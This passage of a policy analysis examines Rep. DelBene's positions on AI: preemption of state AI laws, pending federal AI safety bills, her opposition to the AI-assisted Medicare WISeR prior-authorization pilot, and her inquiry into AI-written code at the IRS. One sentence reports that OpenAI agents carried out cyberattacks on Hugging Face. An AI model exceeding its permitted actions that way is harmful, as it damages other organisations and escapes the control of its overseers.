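Two of the signers, Schrier and Don Beyer, had been among the original cosponsors of DelBene's 2021 privacy bill, which included a sweeping preemption clause. Trahan also signed, and about six months later she herself proposed overriding some state AI laws. These members evidently saw no contradiction between opposing a moratorium and accepting preemption as part of a federal law.

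DelBene did not sign a September 2026 letter either, in which Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders to move quickly on AI safety bills. They wrote it after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Only ten members signed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Her absence is almost no evidence of her position, because so few members signed and the letter was not mainly about state laws.

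### A ban with nothing in its place

In a May 2025 opening statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats, Schrier explained the difference between a moratorium and preemption. She complained that Republicans could have written a law to govern AI, with a preemption clause fitted to its scope, but had instead proposed a ban on enforcement that covered any AI or automated decision system. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, made a similar point. He accepted that Congress can override state AI laws but said it shouldn't when "there are no other protections at the federal level", The Seattle Medium reported.

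Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helped lead the House AI task force, was even more open to preemption. In December 2025 he called differing state laws "not ideal" but said states were justified in acting while Congress had no national framework. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), he would accept preemption in exchange for a "reasonable standard" but said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing."

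This is very close to what DelBene said about privacy in 2021. Her bill would take powers from the states, but it would also give people federal rights and the FTC the staff to enforce them. The bill therefore isn't evidence that she favours a moratorium, which offers neither in return. It also doesn't show that she agrees with Lieu about AI, because a person can want one national rule for privacy notices and still prefer that states experiment with AI.

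### Which privacy arguments carry over to AI

The best argument for uniform AI rules concerns model development, where it is stronger than it is for privacy. A company can show different privacy notices in different states, though this is inconvenient, but training a separate model for each state is impractical. If one large state sets a strict rule for training, developers may have to follow it everywhere, even though people in other states have no vote on it.

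Supporters of preemption also point to cost. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, though far fewer became law. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to override state AI laws, including his own state's, which he said would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". His request appears in testimony by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

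DelBene's concern for small businesses applies only partly to AI laws. Laws about the most powerful models apply to a handful of very large companies, which can afford lawyers in every state. A small firm is more likely to run into laws on the use of AI, for example when it screens job applicants with software. The June draft would override state laws on AI development but not laws on use, so it would do little for the small businesses she worried about in 2021. It would also do little to address her point that people can't keep track of their rights, because those rights are most likely to come from laws on use.

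Tech Policy Press reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has compared a moratorium on state AI laws to the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he said lasted ten years and helped online commerce grow. The original tax moratorium ran for three years, and Congress later extended it. The comparison is also weak because the tax moratorium cost states revenue, while a moratorium on enforcing AI laws could leave people without protection from harm.

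Opponents of uniform rules argue that states learn from local problems and act faster than Congress. The June draft gives them some support, since its requirement for outside audits builds on a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed. A moratorium a year earlier might have prevented that bill. Trahan (2026) also argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that state rules have not driven the industry away, because California's law on advanced models took effect in January 2026 and many leading AI companies are still there. But eleven months is a short time to judge by, and companies rarely move because of one law.

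A weak federal law poses the same danger for AI as for privacy. EPIC's Caitriona Fitzgerald told Congress in June 2026 that the SECURE Data Act would be worse than no federal privacy law, according to an EPIC press release (2026). A preemption clause locks in whatever Congress passes, and AI changes so quickly that a law could be out of date within a year or two. The three-year limit in the June draft partly addresses this, since Congress would have to legislate again or let states regulate again. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a federal minimum that states may exceed. That would protect people better against a weak law, but it would leave companies with the differing state rules that DelBene's bill was meant to end.

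The June draft might also block state privacy rules for AI developers, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore and lawmakers from other states gave a similar warning. Trahan replied that states would keep their authority over discrimination, deception and consumer harm, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). It is unclear whether the draft would block a state law requiring consent before developers train on personal data, because such a law protects consumers by regulating how companies build models. DelBene recommended in 2023 that Congress pass a privacy law first. If Congress passed the draft first instead, people could lose the consent protection with no national privacy standard to replace it.

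### Federal AI legislation in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety. In July 2026 Lieu said he knew of no law with "any guardrails on AI" from House Republican leaders that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). That month Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents.

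A Senate draft from September goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees AI, published her own principles in October (The Daily Chronicle (2026), in *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election*). She had said in January that she wanted a federal standard, balanced against state consumer laws. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to her principles that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state rules (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*).

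Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a model if its developer fails to deal with catastrophic risks. Trump could veto it, and Democrats expect strong opposition from his administration (McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). DelBene has instead named repealing Trump's tariffs as her priority for January. None of her ten posts on X from 21 to 28 November mentioned AI.

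## Letters and bills on AI in Medicare and the tax agency

DelBene's most sustained work on AI concerns the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a Medicare pilot that began on 1 January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired technology companies to review certain treatments before it agrees to pay for them, a practice called prior authorization. DelBene has opposed the pilot since August 2025 with letters, a bill and a resolution. In December 2025 she also questioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about AI-written code. In both cases the government itself uses the AI, so Congress can act through budgets and oversight without first passing the privacy law she wants.

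### How WISeR works

The pilot runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) puts the number of beneficiaries at 6.4 million. WISeR applies only to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Prior authorization was rare there in 2023, at 0.01 decisions per person, compared with 1.8 in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative.

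The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS considers them prone to fraud or overuse. It excluded emergency care and any treatment whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

A doctor sends a request to the contractor for the state, either directly or through Medicare's regional claims processor. The contractor uses AI to help check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. In *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS says it wants automatic approvals "wherever possible". One of the contractor's clinicians must review every denial. The contractor normally has three days to decide, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

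After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, let Medicare deny the claim, and appeal. Doctors may skip prior authorization, but the contractor reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

### What contractors earn

In a March 2026 letter to House appropriators, DelBene and 34 colleagues wrote that WISeR contractors receive "a percentage of the dollar value of the services they deny". In May, her office wrote in *DelBene, Landsman Lead Fight to Overturn AI Program* that WISeR pays companies "based on how many claims they deny". The letter's description is closer to CMS's terms.

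CMS sets out the payment formula in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The formula takes Medicare's average spending on the treatment in the area and reduces it by the percentage of such claims that Medicare denied before the pilot. For each denial, the contractor receives 25% of the result, multiplied by a quality score of 90%, 95% or 100%. It receives nothing for an approval. If the average is $1,000 and Medicare used to deny 10% of claims, a denial earns the contractor $225 with the highest quality score and $202.50 with the lowest.

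DelBene's shorter description leaves out the limits that CMS cites in its defence. According to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor earns nothing from a denial that the doctor later gets reversed. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment, and it must process every resubmission at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor. On its main page about the pilot, CMS says that traditional Medicare pays according to the volume of services, which may itself encourage unnecessary treatment.

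These rules weaken but don't remove the incentive to refuse valid requests. If a doctor gives up after a wrongful denial and no audit catches the mistake, the contractor earns as much as it would for a correct denial. The quality score can cost the contractor at most a tenth of its fee, so deterring wrongful denials depends largely on how willing CMS is to use its stronger penalties. DelBene is right that the incentive favors denial, but its strength depends on how often doctors give up. When she wrote to CMS in June 2026, the agency had not published comprehensive data on the pilot.

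### DelBene's attempts to stop the pilot

In May 2025, a month before CMS announced WISeR, DelBene introduced a bill to reform prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. In August she and Ami Bera, a California Democrat and doctor, led a letter from 17 House Democrats to Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS. They warned that the pilot would "create perverse incentives to put profit over patients", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Lawmakers question adding prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*. In January 2026 her office complained in *DelBene, Frankel Lead Push to Remove Medicare Red Tape* that CMS still had not replied. CMS had replied by June, when DelBene quoted its answer.

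In November 2025 she introduced the *Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act of 2025*, H.R. 5940. Its one operative sentence would bar the health department from implementing WISeR "or any substantially similar model". The bill had not advanced by May 2026, according to its congress.wiki page. A separate bill from December 2025, H.R. 6361, which Congress Docket lists as the *Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act*, has a similar aim. It would also change the law so that CMS could not test prior authorization in traditional Medicare through later payment models.

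Opponents of WISeR made more progress by trying to block its funding. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee unanimously adopted an amendment from Lois Frankel, a Florida Democrat, to block the pilot. Frankel, DelBene and 70 colleagues asked congressional leaders in January to keep the ban in the final funding deal, but the pilot continued. DelBene then led the March letter, which asked for a ban in the 2027 funding bill.

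On 9 June the committee voted unanimously for one, with wording close to hers, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot*. Republicans hold the majority on that committee, so opposition to WISeR is bipartisan. But the funding bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

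DelBene found another way to oppose WISeR in May 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the contractors, so CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. This conclusion let opponents use the Congressional Review Act, which allows Congress to cancel an agency's rule by a resolution of both chambers.

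Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, is the sponsor of the House resolution, and DelBene is a cosponsor, as PRIA's page *HJRES187* shows. They announced it on 20 May, according to *Landsman, DelBene Lead Fight to Overturn AI Model* (2026), from Landsman's office. DelBene's office wrote that the pilot would stop if both chambers passed the resolution, but a joint resolution also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

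On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a matching resolution from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines.

The stopgap law expires on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing a package on 3 December combining new funding with the annual defence bill. That package could include a ban on WISeR. If it does not, the pilot's opponents will have to start again in January, with Democratic majorities but also a president whose administration created the pilot.

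### Evidence of delays and denials in Washington state

The most detailed figures from DelBene's state come from the Washington State Hospital Association, which surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell published the results. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks, and hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. The sample was small, the survey came early in the pilot, and the association had endorsed DelBene's bill. The results are reasonable evidence that some hospitals faced serious delays, but they can't show what share of patients waited that long or how many went without needed care.

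CMS, by contrast, claimed in its reply to DelBene that decisions took between one and about three days. She answered in a June 2026 letter to Oz that this seemed to count only the contractor's time. Doctors also have to wait for a tracking number before they can submit a claim. CMS's guide allows 24 to 36 hours for that number, so this wait can't explain a delay of several weeks. Repeated requests and missing decision letters probably explain more of it. Doctors also reported spending up to 90 minutes on the phone to arrange a call with a reviewer, which took place a week or more later.

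CMS also had doubts about Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington. Hanson reported that CMS told the company in March that it had received several complaints from providers, and cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". This carries some weight because CMS has an interest in defending the pilot. CMS also criticised contractors in New Jersey, Arizona and Ohio, mostly over backlogs, unsent letters and a website that opened late. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

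The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for CMS's records, found reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages released in September, according to Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026). *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain* (2026), from The Seattle Times, describes Washington patients who struggled with delays and denials. These accounts show how delays can affect patients in pain, but not how common the problem is.

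Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records to compare treatment in the six pilot states combined with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments in the analysis, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months.

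The effect is large but does not settle the dispute. Some of the decline may come from doctors who stopped offering the treatments, not from denials. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". CMS would count a drop in wasteful care as a success, while DelBene's case depends on much of the forgone care having been necessary.

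### Which objections depend on AI

DelBene's office often puts AI in the headline, as in *DelBene Leads Push to Stop the Trump Administration from Using AI*. But her bill does not mention AI, and the funding ban she asked for would cover any model that brings prior authorization into traditional Medicare, whether people or software did the reviewing. Her quoted remarks on the bill and the resolution do not mention AI either. Her colleagues did emphasise it. In *Democrats Introduce Legislation to Block Harmful Red Tape in Medicare*, Rick Larsen, another Washington Democrat, said that "people, not unregulated AI" should lead decisions about care.

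Most of DelBene's objections would remain if people did all the reviewing. Doctors would still have to fill in forms and wait for an answer. Contractors would still profit from denials unless CMS paid them differently, for example with a flat fee per review. Private companies would also still make the decisions in a program she calls "a back door to privatizing Medicare".

DelBene bases much of her case on Medicare Advantage, where federal inspectors found that 75% of appealed denials were overturned. Her office once misstated this finding, writing that plans "ultimately approved 75% of requests that were originally denied". The figure covers only appealed denials, which were probably the least justified, so it shows that many denials were wrong but not that three quarters of all denials were.

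A narrower objection, which does depend on AI, is that a clinician who receives a file that software has marked for denial may simply accept that recommendation, especially under a three-day deadline. AI also makes reviews cheaper, which could tempt CMS to extend them to more treatments. But software that immediately approves straightforward requests could shorten the waits DelBene complains about.

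CMS could help settle this by publishing how often its contractors' clinicians overrule the software. In June, DelBene requested detailed figures on waiting times, denials, appeals and reviewers' qualifications, but she did not ask how often clinicians overrule the AI or how well it performs. She did not ask about privacy either, although the contractors handle patients' medical records. CMS requires them to follow HIPAA, so these records already have the kind of protection she wants for other personal data.

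### AI-written code at the tax agency

The letter to the IRS dealt more directly with AI. DelBene and Gwen Moore, a Wisconsin Democrat, led it in December 2025 with other members of the Ways and Means Committee. The IRS planned to use AI tools with systems that include the Individual Master File, its central store of taxpayer records. The file dates from the 1960s and runs on COBOL, a programming language about as old.

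The lawmakers asked how much the IRS was already using AI and what it planned next, according to a release from DelBene's office, *DelBene, Moore Lead Inquiry into How IRS is Using AI*. They asked how the agency would check AI-written code before, during and after its introduction, including for faults that standard tests might miss. They also asked how it would protect taxpayer data under section 6103 of the tax code, which makes tax returns confidential. The release gives a reply deadline of 10 January 2025, evidently an error for 2026.

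DelBene's office cited an unnamed "recent study", which found that AI-generated code is frequently inaccurate and that developers often spent as much time checking and rewriting it as they would have spent writing it themselves, or more. Because the study isn't named, readers can't tell which models or tasks the researchers tested. The finding is also at least a year old, and coding models have improved greatly since then. By late 2026 they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so the study is now poor evidence of how often AI-written code goes wrong.

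The lawmakers' questions have held up better. An error rate that a small company could tolerate would be serious in a system that handles returns for hundreds of millions of people. Strong results on modern software also don't guarantee equally strong results on COBOL code that programmers have been changing for sixty years. A sensible precaution would be to run the old and new code on the same returns and compare the results before switching.

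Someone still had to investigate the differences, and the IRS had lost 25% of its IT staff since early 2025. The loss made AI tools more attractive to the agency and left fewer people who knew the old system well enough to catch a mistake. This shortage was a stronger reason for concern than the study, because developers who spend hours correcting AI-written code are at least finding the errors.

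### From denied care to catastrophic risk

DelBene's work on Medicare and the IRS, like her 2023 criticism of biased facial recognition, concerns harm to particular people, such as a patient who waits weeks for an injection or a taxpayer whose records leak. Agencies and courts can already address such harms through appeals, audits and confidentiality laws.

DelBene's bill, her 2026 letters on WISeR and her office's account of the IRS letter do not mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as developers losing control of a powerful model. The closest they come is the question to the IRS about "unintended behaviors" in AI-written code, which concerns faults in tax software. A letter about back injections is unlikely to discuss catastrophic risk, so its absence does not show that she dismisses it.
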